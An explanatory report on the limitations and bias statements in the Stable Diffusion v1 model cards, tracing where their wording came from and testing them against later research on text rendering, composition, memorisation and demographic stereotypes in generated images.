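# Limitations and biases stated in the Stable Diffusion v1 model cards, and what others later found in the model and its LAION training data

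## What did the Stable Diffusion v1 cards admit?

Stable Diffusion v1 is a family of models, released in August 2022, that generate images from text descriptions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen could already do this, but both companies kept their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, private. The developers of Stable Diffusion put theirs online, so anyone with a good consumer graphics card could run the model at home. They also published model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, what it was trained on, how well it performs and where it fails. The Stable Diffusion v1 cards contain a list of technical limitations and a paragraph on bias. Whether those admissions were accurate and complete depends on exactly what the developers wrote and where they got it.

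According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work. Rombach's research group was formerly the CompVis lab at Heidelberg, and the models are published under the CompVis name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. Stability AI, a London start-up, trained the model on its own computing cluster, with support from two open research communities, EleutherAI and LAION. According to the news site ActuIA, Stability AI announced access for about 1,000 researchers on 10 August, and the weights became public on 22 August. CompVis published four checkpoints (saved states of the model at different points in its training), numbered v1-1 to v1-4, each with a card by Rombach and Esser. Runway later published another, v1.5, which those cards do not cover.

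### The model and its training data

The model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, an autoencoder compressed each image into a small grid of numbers. The developers added random noise to the grid and trained a network to predict that noise, given the noisy grid and the image's caption. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and subtracts the noise it predicts, step by step. The autoencoder then expands the result to full size.

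Stable Diffusion v1 uses one version of CLIP, an OpenAI model, to turn prompts into numbers for its network. CLIP converts both images and texts into lists of numbers, and an image and a text that belong together get similar lists. The similarity of two lists therefore works as a score for how well a text matches an image. Another version of CLIP had already been used to select the images in the training data.

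That data came from LAION-5B. LAION began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted links to images that had alt text, the description that a web page's code attaches to an image. This gave about 50 billion candidate pairs of image and text. LAION used CLIP to score how similar the text and image in each pair were, and discarded English pairs scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26. It published the remaining 5.85 billion pairs as a list of links and captions, without the images. The list has three parts: 2.32 billion entries with English captions (LAION-2B-en), 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify. The similarity cut-off tested only whether the text fit the picture. It did not check whether the picture was lawful, whether it appeared many times, or which people the collection as a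 whole depicted.

Each checkpoint learned from a different selection, which CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* sets out as follows.

| Checkpoint | Continues from | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | (start) | 237,000 steps at 256×256 pixels on LAION-2B-en, then 194,000 steps at 512×512 on "laion-high-resolution", 170 million LAION-5B images of at least 1024×1024 |
| v1-2 | v1-1 | 515,000 steps at 512×512 on "laion-improved-aesthetics" |
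| v1-3 | v1-2 | 195,000 steps on the same subset, with 10% of captions left out |
| v1-4 | v1-2 | 225,000 steps on "laion-aesthetics v2 5+", with 10% of captions left out |

Leaving out some captions during training teaches the network to generate images both with and without a prompt. At generation time, the user can exaggerate the difference between the two so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. The "aesthetics" subset used for v1-2 and v1-3 holds English-captioned images of at least 512×512 pixels that probably have no watermark and that scored above 5 on a model's prediction of how attractive people would find them. Stability AI built its aesthetic filter on ratings from Stable Diffusion's alpha testers, so the taste of a few early users helped determine which images the later checkpoints were trained on. The selection was also narrower than "trained on LAION-5B" suggests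 because, if every step used the batch of 2,048 images given in the card, the first phase of v1-1 went through about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of LAION-2B-en, and no later phase drew on the whole English set.

The record is inconsistent about how v1-4 was trained. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described it as v1-3 with a few extra training steps (470,000 against 440,000), but according to the cards, v1-3 and v1-4 each continued separately from v1-2. The gap of 30,000 steps is the same in both accounts, so a single continuous run is at least possible.

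### The list of limitations

Rombach and Esser listed eight limitations in the finished cards:

- "The model does not achieve perfect photorealism."
- "The model cannot render legible text." A shop sign or a book cover comes out as shapes that merely resemble letters.
- The model "does not perform well on more difficult tasks which involve compositionality", meaning the ability to give each object in a prompt its own properties and place. They gave "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" as an example.
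- "Faces and people in general may not be generated properly."
- The model learned mainly from English captions and "will not work as well" with prompts in any other language.
- "The autoencoding part of the model is lossy." A colour image of 512×512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The autoencoder reduces it to a grid of 64×64 cells with four numbers each, 16,384 in all, and cannot restore every detail from a forty-eighth of the data.
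- LAION-5B "contains adult material and is not fit for product use" without further "safety mechanisms and considerations". The grammar leaves open whether the dataset or the model is unfit, and "adult material" is a poor description of the child sexual abuse material that Stanford researchers reported in 2023.
- "No additional measures were used to deduplicate the dataset", and as a result the developers observed "some degree of memorization" of images that occur in it more than once. Memorisation here means that the model can reproduce a training picture instead of making a new one. The card has a link to a search tool for the training data, with which a user might recognise such a copy.

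The item on text is absolute, the one on faces is qualified with "may", and the one on memorisation describes an observation without giving a rate. The list names kinds of failure but not how often they occur, so a reader can't tell whether faces fail one time in two or one time in fifty. It also doesn't help in choosing between checkpoints. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* repeats the v1-1 card's eight items word for word, despite more than 700,000 steps of training between the two versions.

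Each card opens by describing Stable Diffusion as "capable of generating photo-realistic images given any text input", but later states that the model does not achieve perfect photorealism. Read strictly, the two statements are compatible, because photo-realistic images can be imperfect. The words "any text input" are harder to defend. By the developers' own account, the model is likely to handle poorly a prompt in Turkish, or one asking for a legible street sign or a red cube on a blue sphere.

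Rombach (2022), in *stable diffusion*, added the first card to the project's code on GitHub. That card contains the denial but not the opening claim that contradicts it. On the day of the public release, patrickvonplaten, in *Update README.md*, added the claim in a new introduction at the top of the v1-4 card on Hugging Face. The same edit included the unfinished sentence that the checkpoint had been "fine-tuned on X steps on Y with Z", which suggests it was written in a hurry.

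None of the eight items is based on a published measurement. The cards report one evaluation, which used 10,000 random prompts from the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The developers generated images at eight settings of guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and plotted the results to show "the relative improvements of the checkpoints". They said they had not optimised for FID, a standard score for how closely the overall statistics of a batch of generated images match those of a batch of real photographs. An experiment like this can show that v1-4 is better than v1-1 on ordinary English captions, but it included no other languages, no test of lettering, no count of malformed faces and no record of who appears in the pictures.

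At the time of the research release, more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day, which could have been used for such tests. Stability AI wrote that this output had yielded "numerous insights", but the cards include no figures from it.

### The bias paragraph and its model

In the cards' paragraph on bias, Rombach and Esser wrote that image generation models can "reinforce or exacerbate social biases". Because the training images, drawn from LAION-2B-en, had mainly English captions, they thought that material from communities using other languages was "likely to be insufficiently accounted for". They added that this affects the model's output, "as white and western cultures are often set as the default", and that prompts in other languages give significantly worse results.

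The developers attributed this bias to the use of English captions. That is plausible, but English captions are an imperfect sign of Western content because many people in India and Nigeria publish in English. The developers did not test the link. The paragraph also contains nothing about gender, occupations, or how the model depicts people from outside the West when a prompt does name them.

Most of the wording in the cards came from Hugging Face's *DALL·E Mini Model Card*, as a comparison of the texts shows. According to a note at the foot of the cards, they are "based on the DALL-E Mini model card". DALL-E Mini was an open attempt by Boris Dayma and colleagues to reproduce OpenAI's original DALL-E. Ten people, including Dayma, wrote its card.

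| DALL-E Mini | Stable Diffusion v1 |
|---|---|
| "Faces and people in general are not generated properly" | "Faces and people in general may not be generated properly" |
| "only been trained with English descriptions" | "trained mainly with English captions" |
| Material from other languages was "not utilized" | "likely to be insufficiently accounted for" |
| "This affects all output of the model" | "This affects the overall output of the model" |
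| "white and Western culture asserted as a default" | "white and western cultures are often set as the default" |
| "may also reinforce or exacerbate societal biases" | "can also reinforce or exacerbate social biases" |
| Non-English prompts give "observably lower quality" | "significantly worse" |

Most of the changes soften the original, some of them with good reason. "Mainly" is more accurate than "only", since v1-1 was trained for 194,000 steps on high-resolution images from LAION-5B as a whole. The last two rows make the statement firmer. But the best-known sentence in the cards, about white and Western cultures, was first written about a different model, with a different design, trained on about 15 million images. LAION-2B-en is more than 150 times that size. Rombach and Esser may have checked their own model's images and found that the sentence still held, but they left no record of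 doing so.

The Stable Diffusion v1 cards did not carry over several parts of the DALL-E Mini card. That card has a content warning above its bias section and an acknowledgement that the extent of the model's biases was still undocumented. It then reports findings from its writers' own analyses. Generated images could include harmful stereotypes about protected classes and about social and occupational groups. People in the images tended to look white to the analysts, and people of colour were underrepresented. Some images showed differences in power, with white people in positions of privilege. The section ends with recommendations to make users aware of the biases, to filter out problematic content (for instance with automated detectors of violence or pornography), and to work towards balanced representation, for example by curating the training data. The bias section of the v1-1 card contains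 nothing equivalent to these findings or recommendations.

The Stable Diffusion developers kept the DALL-E Mini card's general statement about a white and Western default but dropped its specific findings. They could fairly argue that the findings concerned DALL-E Mini, and that copying them into the card for an untested model would have meant inventing results. But the same argument applies to the statement they kept. The specific findings were also a ready-made list of things to check. Without them, readers of the Stable Diffusion cards learn that a default exists, but not that they should look at who the model draws as a boss and who as a servant.

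### How the text changed

Rombach's first card, from the research release, covers three checkpoints and lists seven limitations, but it omits the one about duplicates and memorisation. That limitation was still missing on 22 August when patrickvonplaten, in *Update README.md*, retitled the general card as a card for v1-4. Hugging Face's *Update README.md* added it later that day. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4 Commit History* (2022) lists sixteen edits to the card on 22 August. None of them is under Rombach's or Esser's name, though the card still named both as its writers.

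Meanwhile, Esser was revising the copy on GitHub, and the two texts began to differ. In *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, Esser (2022) added the same item on memorisation and changed the description of the training data from LAION-2B-en to LAION-5B "and subsets thereof", which fits the high-resolution phase better. He also ended the bias paragraph with a new sentence, saying that the model mirrors and worsens biases so strongly that "viewer discretion must be advised", whatever the prompt or the user's intent. This is by far the strongest warning either developer wrote about Stable Diffusion v1, because it means users should expect biased pictures even from a harmless prompt. It is absent from the Hugging Face cards for v1-1 and v1-3, and from a full copy of the v1-4 card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, so anyone who read only the page with the weights would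 have missed it. The Hugging Face card for version 2 includes the sentence, with the version number changed.

The v1-4 card gained a section on the safety checker, a filter that runs after the model has made an image. The cards for v1-1 and v1-3 have no such section. On CompVis's own page, natolambert proposed the text in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, and the change went in on 30 August 2022, eight days after the public release. According to the section, users should run the model with this filter, which uses CLIP's numerical representations to compare each finished image with a fixed set of "NSFW" (not safe for work) concepts, each weighted by hand. The concepts are "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. In the discussion under the proposal, a user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detects besides nudity, so that people could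 know what it blocks and whether it blocks too much. A participant passed the question on to two colleagues, and the thread ends there.

Keeping the filter's concepts secret gave limited protection because the filter was code on the user's own computer. In the sample script that Esser published, a few lines replace a flagged image with "rick.jpeg", and anyone who could run the script could delete those lines. Stability AI advertised that users could easily adjust the filter's parameters.

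### Research only, under a commercial licence

All the cards have the sentence "The model is intended for research purposes only." When Rombach wrote it, the licence for the research release also limited the weights to research and forbade anyone to pass them on without the developers' consent. According to the project's front page, access was by request, for academic purposes, "to prevent misuse and harm".

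On 22 August Esser replaced those terms with the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence. It grants everyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable copyright licence to the model but prohibits eleven kinds of use, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassment, discrimination and giving medical advice. It does not prohibit selling a product, and Stability AI told the public that the licence allows commercial use and that users are responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The card's licence entry changed from "Proprietary" to the new name, but the sentence about research stayed the same.

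The developers were aware of the gap. On the revised front page, Esser noted that the licence permits commercial use but advised against putting the weights into services or products without additional safety mechanisms, and called them "research artifacts". LAION had similarly advised people to use the dataset only for academic research. This advice was not binding. The licence is binding, but it omits the card's main restriction despite being, in its own words, "informed by the model card". The card's list of research uses also includes making artworks and "applications in educational or creative tools". These items were adapted from the DALL-E Mini card, which listed them under downstream use and did not label them all as research. In announcing the public release, Stability AI invited readers to try DreamStudio, its hosted image generator, and promised access through a programming interface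 soon.

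## Were the technical admissions accurate, and what caused the faults?

Rombach and Esser listed the model's technical faults without saying how often they occurred, and gave no cause for most of them. Other researchers provided much of this missing information within fifteen months of the release. They tested lettering, composition, photorealism and memorisation, and found all four faults. The cards' wording was nearly exact on lettering and fair on memorisation, but far too mild on composition and photorealism.

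### What the autoencoder loses

Every picture from Stable Diffusion v1 passes through the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's compressed grid limits how much fine detail the rest of the model can control. Each cell in the grid represents a patch of 8×8 pixels with four numbers instead of 192 colour values (64 pixels in three colours), a 48-fold reduction. Those four numbers are more finely graded than colour values, which have only 256 levels, so the loss of information is less than 48-fold, but it is still severe for anything small.

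On a distant shop sign with letters eight pixels tall, each letter gets roughly one cell. A cell's four numbers could easily identify one letter out of 26, but they must also encode its colour, its exact position and whatever is behind it. A face 40 pixels wide covers 25 cells, which hold 100 numbers in place of 4,800 colour values, and an eye gets about one cell. The decoder fills in something that resembles a letter or an eye, often the wrong one. In a portrait, a face 256 pixels wide has over a thousand cells, so compression probably isn't the cause of mismatched eyes.

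Rombach, Esser and three co-authors introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which also tests how faithfully autoencoders of different shapes rebuild photographs. The test uses peak signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels. Higher is better, and 24 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the full brightness range.

| Patch per cell | Numbers per cell | Numbers for a 512×512 image | Fidelity (decibels) |
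|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 pixels | 2 | 131,072 | 32.47 |
| 4×4 | 3 | 49,152 | 27.53 |
| 8×8 (the shape used in Stable Diffusion v1) | 4 | 16,384 | 24.19 |
| 16×16 | 16 | 16,384 | 24.08 |
| 16×16 | 8 | 8,192 | 21.94 |

In these five cases, fidelity closely follows the total count of numbers. Larger patches barely reduce fidelity if each cell holds enough numbers to compensate, so a later designer could recover detail by adding numbers to each cell without making the grid finer.

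The developers accepted the loss because denoising a small grid takes little computation. They trained models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a single graphics processor for two million steps each. The model working on 8×8 patches ended with an FID 38 points better than the one working directly on pixels. In the same paper, they warned that reconstruction could become a "bottleneck" in tasks that need pixel-level accuracy, and that warning was about the 4×4 version, which compresses images less. In the cards, this became the statement that the autoencoder is "lossy", which is correct, but few readers would gather from it that small faces and small print were at risk.

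In *TextDiffuser*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a system for lettering on v1.5 and ran into this limit when the autoencoder had trouble rebuilding images with small characters. Some later developers changed this part of the design. DeepFloyd's IF, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) compared with Stable Diffusion in *GenEval*, avoids the compression by generating pixels directly. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) observes that encoding discards most fine details. It proposes training the autoencoder partly by having it predict hidden parts of images, so that the grid captures whole objects first and then their finer patterns.

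The admission about faces got less attention. Ghosh and colleagues could automatically count the people in a picture but not their fingers. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) compares 26 models on 25 measures, none of which covers malformed faces. The arithmetic supports the card for small faces, but it remains unclear whether "may not be generated properly" was too mild for faces in general.

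### Why the model could not spell

Compression can't be the main reason for illegible signs, because large letters came out wrong too. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) addressed the model card's statement that the model "cannot render legible text" and looked for the cause in the text encoder. Stability AI had by then repeated the statement in the card for version 2.1.

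Before an encoder such as CLIP processes a prompt, software splits the prompt into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with an identification number. A common word is often a single piece, so the encoder receives one number that does not represent the word's letters or their order. It can learn the spelling only indirectly, through training.

Liu and colleagues tested how much spelling such encoders pick up by having language models write out words letter by letter. Accuracy on the most common English words was 66% with the encoder of T5-XXL, a large model that reads word pieces, and 98% with ByT5-XXL, which reads text byte by byte. The word-piece models did worse on the most common words than on moderately rare ones. This reverses the usual pattern, but it makes sense because 87% of the most common words were single pieces for T5, while rarer words were split into several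 pieces that revealed some of their spelling. The test did not include Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, which also reads word pieces.

Liu and colleagues then trained image generators that differed only in their text encoder. They inserted 500 words into the prompt "A sign with the word ... written on it", made four images for each, and read the results with text-recognition software. Replacing T5 with ByT5 raised accuracy by at least 25 percentage points on the most common words and 30 on the rarest. The generators with T5 also made mistakes such as "fighted" for "fought", which suggests that they inferred a word's form from its meaning. All the models that took individual characters as input did better than v1.5, DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen and Parti, which do not.

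The experiment also counts against two other explanations, that Stable Diffusion v1's grid was too small to hold readable words and that training images contained too little text. The generators produced readable words in images of only 64×64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values, which is fewer than the 16,384 numbers in the grid. In a sample of 100 images from LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset, about 71 contained text, and in about 60 the text corresponded to the caption. The encoder does not explain every error, because even with ByT5 the generators sometimes dropped, merged or repeated letters. The researchers attributed those errors to the part of the model that draws the image.

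Chen and colleagues measured the fault on a larger scale, with 5,414 prompts that asked for text on posters, book covers and the like. An image counted as accurate only if its text matched the request exactly.

| System | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.03% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2.6% |
| ControlNet, given outlines of the printed words | 23.9% |
| TextDiffuser | 56.1% |

Their results list the first system only as "Stable Diffusion", but v1.5 is the most likely version because they built TextDiffuser on it. IF's low score fits the spelling explanation. IF has a larger text encoder than Stable Diffusion's and no lossy autoencoder, but its encoder, T5-XXL, takes word pieces as input rather than individual letters.

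In TextDiffuser's first stage, a network decides where each requested word should go, and ordinary software renders the letters there in a standard font. In the second, the image model receives this map of letters along with the prompt. Chen and colleagues kept v1.5's autoencoder and CLIP encoder, added about 3% to the model's size, and retrained it for four days on eight graphics processors. Their result shows that the failure to render legible text was not inherent in the model's underlying design. The model card's "cannot render legible text" was almost true of the model as released, since only about one requested word in 36 appeared somewhere in the images. Because the blunt warning was so rarely wrong, it was probably better for users than a hedged one.

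The 2023 scores were soon out of date. *Refining Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports 67% exact matches on the same benchmark for a method that corrects the layout and then repaints misspelled words. *TextDiffuser-RL* (2025) lists several more systems tested on it. By then, researchers were pursuing better layout, control of style and the ability to run on modest hardware as well as accuracy.

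### A red cube on a blue sphere

The cards' example of a hard prompt requires the model to put the cube above the sphere and to keep the red on the cube and the blue on the sphere. Ghosh and colleagues tested these two abilities separately, using templated prompts about everyday objects, such as "a photo of a dog above a chair" and "a photo of a red dog and a blue chair". They generated four images for each prompt. Object-detection software located the objects, and another model identified their colours. An image passed only if it matched everything in the prompt. This automatic marking agreed with human judges 83% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 88% of the time.

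| Model | Two objects present | Right position | Right colours on two objects | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | 31% | 2% | 5% | 41% |
| v1-4 | 36% | 1% | 7% | 42% |
| v1.5 | 38% | 4% | 6% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% | 7% | 17% | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 15% | 23% | 55% |
| IF-XL | 74% | 13% | 35% | 61% |

v1-4's 1% on position prompts amounts to about four correct images out of 400 (100 prompts with four images each), so "does not perform well" is an understatement. The phrase "more difficult tasks" is also misleading, because v1-4 often failed at the simpler task of drawing both objects, which has to succeed before their positions or colours can matter. In nearly two thirds of the images for prompts that asked only for two objects, at least one was missing or unrecognisable.

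The average hardly moved between v1-1 and v1.5, so CompVis had no reason to reword this item from one card to the next.

A plausible cause is that OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions among many alternatives. A rough list of what a picture contains is usually enough for that. The alternatives to "a red cube and a blue sphere" rarely include the same caption with the colours swapped, so the training did little to make CLIP record which colour belongs to which object. Stable Diffusion v1 receives a separate set of numbers for each word piece in the prompt, so the pairing may not be lost entirely, but all of those numbers come from an encoder trained in this way.

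The scores partly support this explanation. All the v1 checkpoints share one encoder and score about the same, while version 2, which has a larger encoder trained on different data, scores clearly higher. But the three sizes of IF also share one encoder, and their success at colouring two objects rose from 14% to 35% as the rest of the model grew. Their position scores did not rise steadily.

The training data may be at fault as well. As a baseline, Ghosh and colleagues used CLIP to find the closest real images in LAION-5B for each prompt. These images scored 3% on position and zero on colouring two objects. Combinations like those in the prompts, such as a blue cow, are rare on the web, so a model trained on web images has few examples to learn from. But the baseline can't show whether the fault lies in the data or in CLIP, because the search used the same version of CLIP that processes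 Stable Diffusion v1's prompts. If CLIP often fails to match colours to the right objects, the search results would suffer too.

*RAISE* (2026) reports an average of 94% on this benchmark, with 100% for two objects and 98% for the colour of a single object. RAISE works on top of an existing image model without retraining it. It breaks the prompt into requirements, checks the pictures against them with vision software, and makes revisions where something is missing. Its score therefore benefits from checks and further attempts that v1-4 did not have, but the gap between 42% and 94% is far too large for the difference in procedure to explain. A prompt like the red cube is no longer a good example of what image generators can't do.

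### How far from a photograph

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* had at least five people rate each image from 1 (looks AI-generated) to 5 (looks like a real photo). Real photographs averaged 4.48. None of the 26 models, which included v1-4 and v1.5, averaged above 3.

By this measure, "does not achieve perfect photorealism" understates the shortfall. Real photographs did not get a perfect score either, but the models scored about one and a half points below them on a scale that spans four points. The cards' opening claim of "photo-realistic images given any text input" seems even less accurate. Models with extra training on photographs were among the best rated, while those with extra training on art tended to score lower. This suggests that some of the shortfall came from the choice of training images, which users of an open model could change.

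### Copies of training images

The developers explained only one of these five admitted faults, attributing memorisation to duplicates in the training data. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tested this explanation on v1-4 in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023).

The researchers looked for near-duplicates among 160 million training images and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they flagged them as a likely copy and compared them with the training data. They counted a picture as extracted if its typical difference from the original was no more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure they recovered 94 training images. They found 13 more near-copies by eye. The paper gives the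 total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.

The 94 images amount to one for every 3,700 captions, and those captions were chosen because copying was likely, so the risk for an ordinary prompt must be much lower. The copies could be almost exact, however. With the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", v1-4 reproduced a photograph of the American evangelist with a difference of only 0.031. The autoencoder test above implies a typical error of about 0.06 on the same scale, so the copy was at least as close to the original as the compression usually allows.

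Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but that alone proves little because Nasr and colleagues had searched among duplicates. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual training images and recovered none, which supports the developers' explanation, at least for v1-4. From Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on fewer images, they recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated training images and three unusual ones that occurred only once.

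The count for v1-4 is a minimum because the search covered only 160 million images, while v1-1 was first trained on a much larger set, and because the strict definition excludes a new but recognisable picture of a real person. The attack also depended on knowing the captions. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this reliance on prompts, captions or access to the training data as a general weakness of earlier extraction methods.

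"Some degree of memorization" was about right as a summary, but it left out what the model had memorised. Of the extracted images, 58% had a recognisable person as the main subject, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse. A user who generated one of them would have had no sign that it was a copy without searching the training data.

Removing duplicates would have helped but would not have been a complete defence. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, still lists it as one. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, IF and Midjourney v4 with far less computation than the earlier attack. Some came from systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Many of these were what Webster calls "template verbatims", in which most of a training image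 reappears intact but part of it varies. A simple comparison of whole images can miss them.

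## Does the model treat white and Western people as the default?

The model cards' statement that white and Western cultures are often the default was untested, but later audits support it for both v1-4 and Stable Diffusion 2.1. The audits also show that the statement is incomplete, because the default skin colour in v1-4 depended on the role. When the prompt didn't specify skin colour, the model generated pale software developers and dark-skinned thieves. It also had strong gender defaults, which the cards do not mention.

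### How an audit works

To audit an image generator for bias, researchers write prompts that don't specify a trait such as gender or skin colour, generate many images from each prompt, and record how the trait appears in them. Some researchers ask people to judge the images, while others use software. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) uses both methods to audit Stable Diffusion v1 and DALL·E 2.

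A generated person has no race, gender or nationality, so a label describes only how the person looks to a viewer or a classifier. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled 648 web images by perceived gender and race. Their agreement on race was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they often disagreed over who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern. The researchers' classifier never labelled someone male whom the annotators saw as female, or the reverse. Counts by gender are therefore more reliable than counts by race, although most audits allow only two genders.

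The result also depends on what the generated images are compared with. If 10% of the engineers in them are women, that is far from an even split, but it might be close to the share of women among engineers in some country or in the training images.

### What "a person" looks like

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, made the most direct test of the cards' sentence, though on Stable Diffusion 2.1, not v1. They generated 50 images for each of 136 English prompts. The base prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and the others added a gender, a continent or one of 27 countries. To compare two prompts, they averaged CLIP similarity scores over all 2,500 pairs of images.

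The images of "a person" were most similar to those of a person from Europe (with a similarity score of 0.71) and from North America (0.68). Africa and Asia scored just over 0.4. Among countries, the United States scored highest, at 0.77, and Papua New Guinea lowest, at 0.31. The difference between "a man" (0.64) and "a woman" (0.59) was much smaller.

These scores reflect the whole picture, including clothes and background, so a high score does not prove that two people have the same skin colour. Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the images, and saw light-skinned faces for "a person" and for the places that scored close to it. That check is stronger evidence than the exact scores, since the paper gives two different values for Africa. CLIP could also be biased. They answered that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP too, but a bias shared by the generator and the measuring tool would not cancel out.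 They also describe the version of CLIP used in v1, while version 2.1 has a different encoder.

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) tested v1-4 with 100 images per prompt. The researchers compared each generated face with photographs of people who had identified themselves as white, Black or Asian, and assigned it to the group whose average CLIP representation was nearest. They classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. The figure may be somewhat too high because Latino and Middle Eastern faces could be counted as white, but the researchers also described the faces as almost exclusively pale.

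The same team also generated pictures of household objects, first without naming a location and then with North America, Asia or Africa in the prompt. The pictures made without a location were closest to the North American ones for all the backyards, 99% of the front doors and armchairs, and 96% of the kitchens. Europe was not among the options, so a Danish kitchen would probably have counted as North American. The test therefore supports the cards' description of the default as "western" better than the researchers' conclusion that it is American.

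White people were not the default for every prompt, however, so someone who relied on the model cards when illustrating an article about crime would have expected the wrong bias. "A poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced faces with dark skin, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with beards. In v1-4's images, most cooks were non-white and most chefs were white, although in the United States the share of white people is higher among cooks than among chefs.

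Bianchi and colleagues found that users often could not override the default by writing a more specific prompt. Most images generated for "a white poor person" still showed people with dark skin, and a request for an African man with his mansion produced a simple hut or a broken building. Adding "from diverse cultures" helped with software developers and flight attendants, but not with terrorists.

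### Gender and work

A user named trafagar reported in *Missing mention of gender bias in Model Card*, on the Hugging Face page for v1-4, that the model mostly showed engineers, programmers and data scientists as male, and nurses, teachers and secretaries as female. The user argued that the card should mention this because it already had a bias section. The only reply was that the model had learned this from the media, and to "Blame it on humanity". Even if that is true, it isn't a reason to leave the problem out of the card.

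In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues measured the pattern in v1-4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 without assigning a gender or race to individual images. They first generated 2,040 images from prompts that named various genders and ethnicities or left them out, and used software to sort the images into 24 groups by appearance. They then generated images of people in 146 professions (for example, 210 per system for "laboratory technician") and matched each image to the most similar group.

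One group contained 40.1% of all the profession pictures. The prompts behind this group mostly specified a man or no gender, and a white person or no ethnicity, though some specified a Latino person. When a prompt didn't state gender or ethnicity, the person often looked like a white man, which is a default in the sense the cards describe.

To compare the pictures with the US workforce, the researchers ranked the professions by their share of women and divided them into fifths. They did the same for the share of Black workers.

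| Professions | Women in US workforce | v1-4 images in groups tied to "woman" | Black people in US workforce | v1-4 images in groups tied to "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 14.4% | 11.2% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 22.1% | 16.8% |

v1-4 was close to the workforce in professions that are nearly all male or nearly all female. It departed most from it in mixed ones, where women make up about half of the workers but appeared in only about a third of the pictures. For Black people the shortfall was smaller, with an average of 10% in the pictures and 12% in the workforce. The real gap may be wider, because the groups tied to "Black" also include pictures from prompts such as "Multiracial" and "Pacific Islander".

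This result is milder than the 99% white software developers that Bianchi and colleagues found. They tested ten occupations, some of them chosen because the real workforce was already lopsided, so their examples show how bad the skew could get, while the 146 professions show the average. That average is measured against the United States workforce, and a model that matched it perfectly would still draw far too few Asian and African people for a user in most of the world.

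The cards also don't warn that the model sexualises women. When Ghosh and Caliskan tested version 2.1, the safety filter blacked out some pictures of women from Latin America, so they ran a nudity classifier on the rest. On its 0-to-1 scale for sexually suggestive images, "woman from Venezuela" averaged 0.77, "woman from Colombia" 0.73 and "woman from the UK" 0.16. The researchers described this as a pattern affecting women of colour, including Egyptians, but their scores support it well only for Latin America and Mexico. Egyptian women scored 0.28, slightly below American women at 0.32, and Ethiopian and Japanese women scored below British women.

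### Portraits classed as Asian

One audit seems to contradict the model cards. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Generative AI*, generated two portraits for each of 1,016 occupations and used DeepFace software to sort the faces by race. DeepFace classed more than half of the faces from "Stable Diffusion" as Asian and 5% as Black.

However, they used Realistic Vision, one of many models made by training Stable Diffusion further. Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 other popular models built on Stable Diffusion and found that the diversity of their pictures seemed to depend on that further training. Zhou and colleagues also suspected that Realistic Vision's training data influenced the result. DeepFace had to place every face in one of six categories, which may have added errors. The result is a good reason not to assume that every product with "Stable Diffusion" in its name has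 the same default, but it is not evidence against the cards' statement about v1.

The gender result did fit the usual pattern, as women made up 35% of the Realistic Vision portraits. The researchers concluded that all the generators they tested exaggerated real disparities, but for Black people that depends on the comparison. Black people's 5% share was well below their share of the US workforce (12.6%), but nearly the same as their share of the first ten Google image results for the same occupations (5.4%).

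### Prompts in other languages

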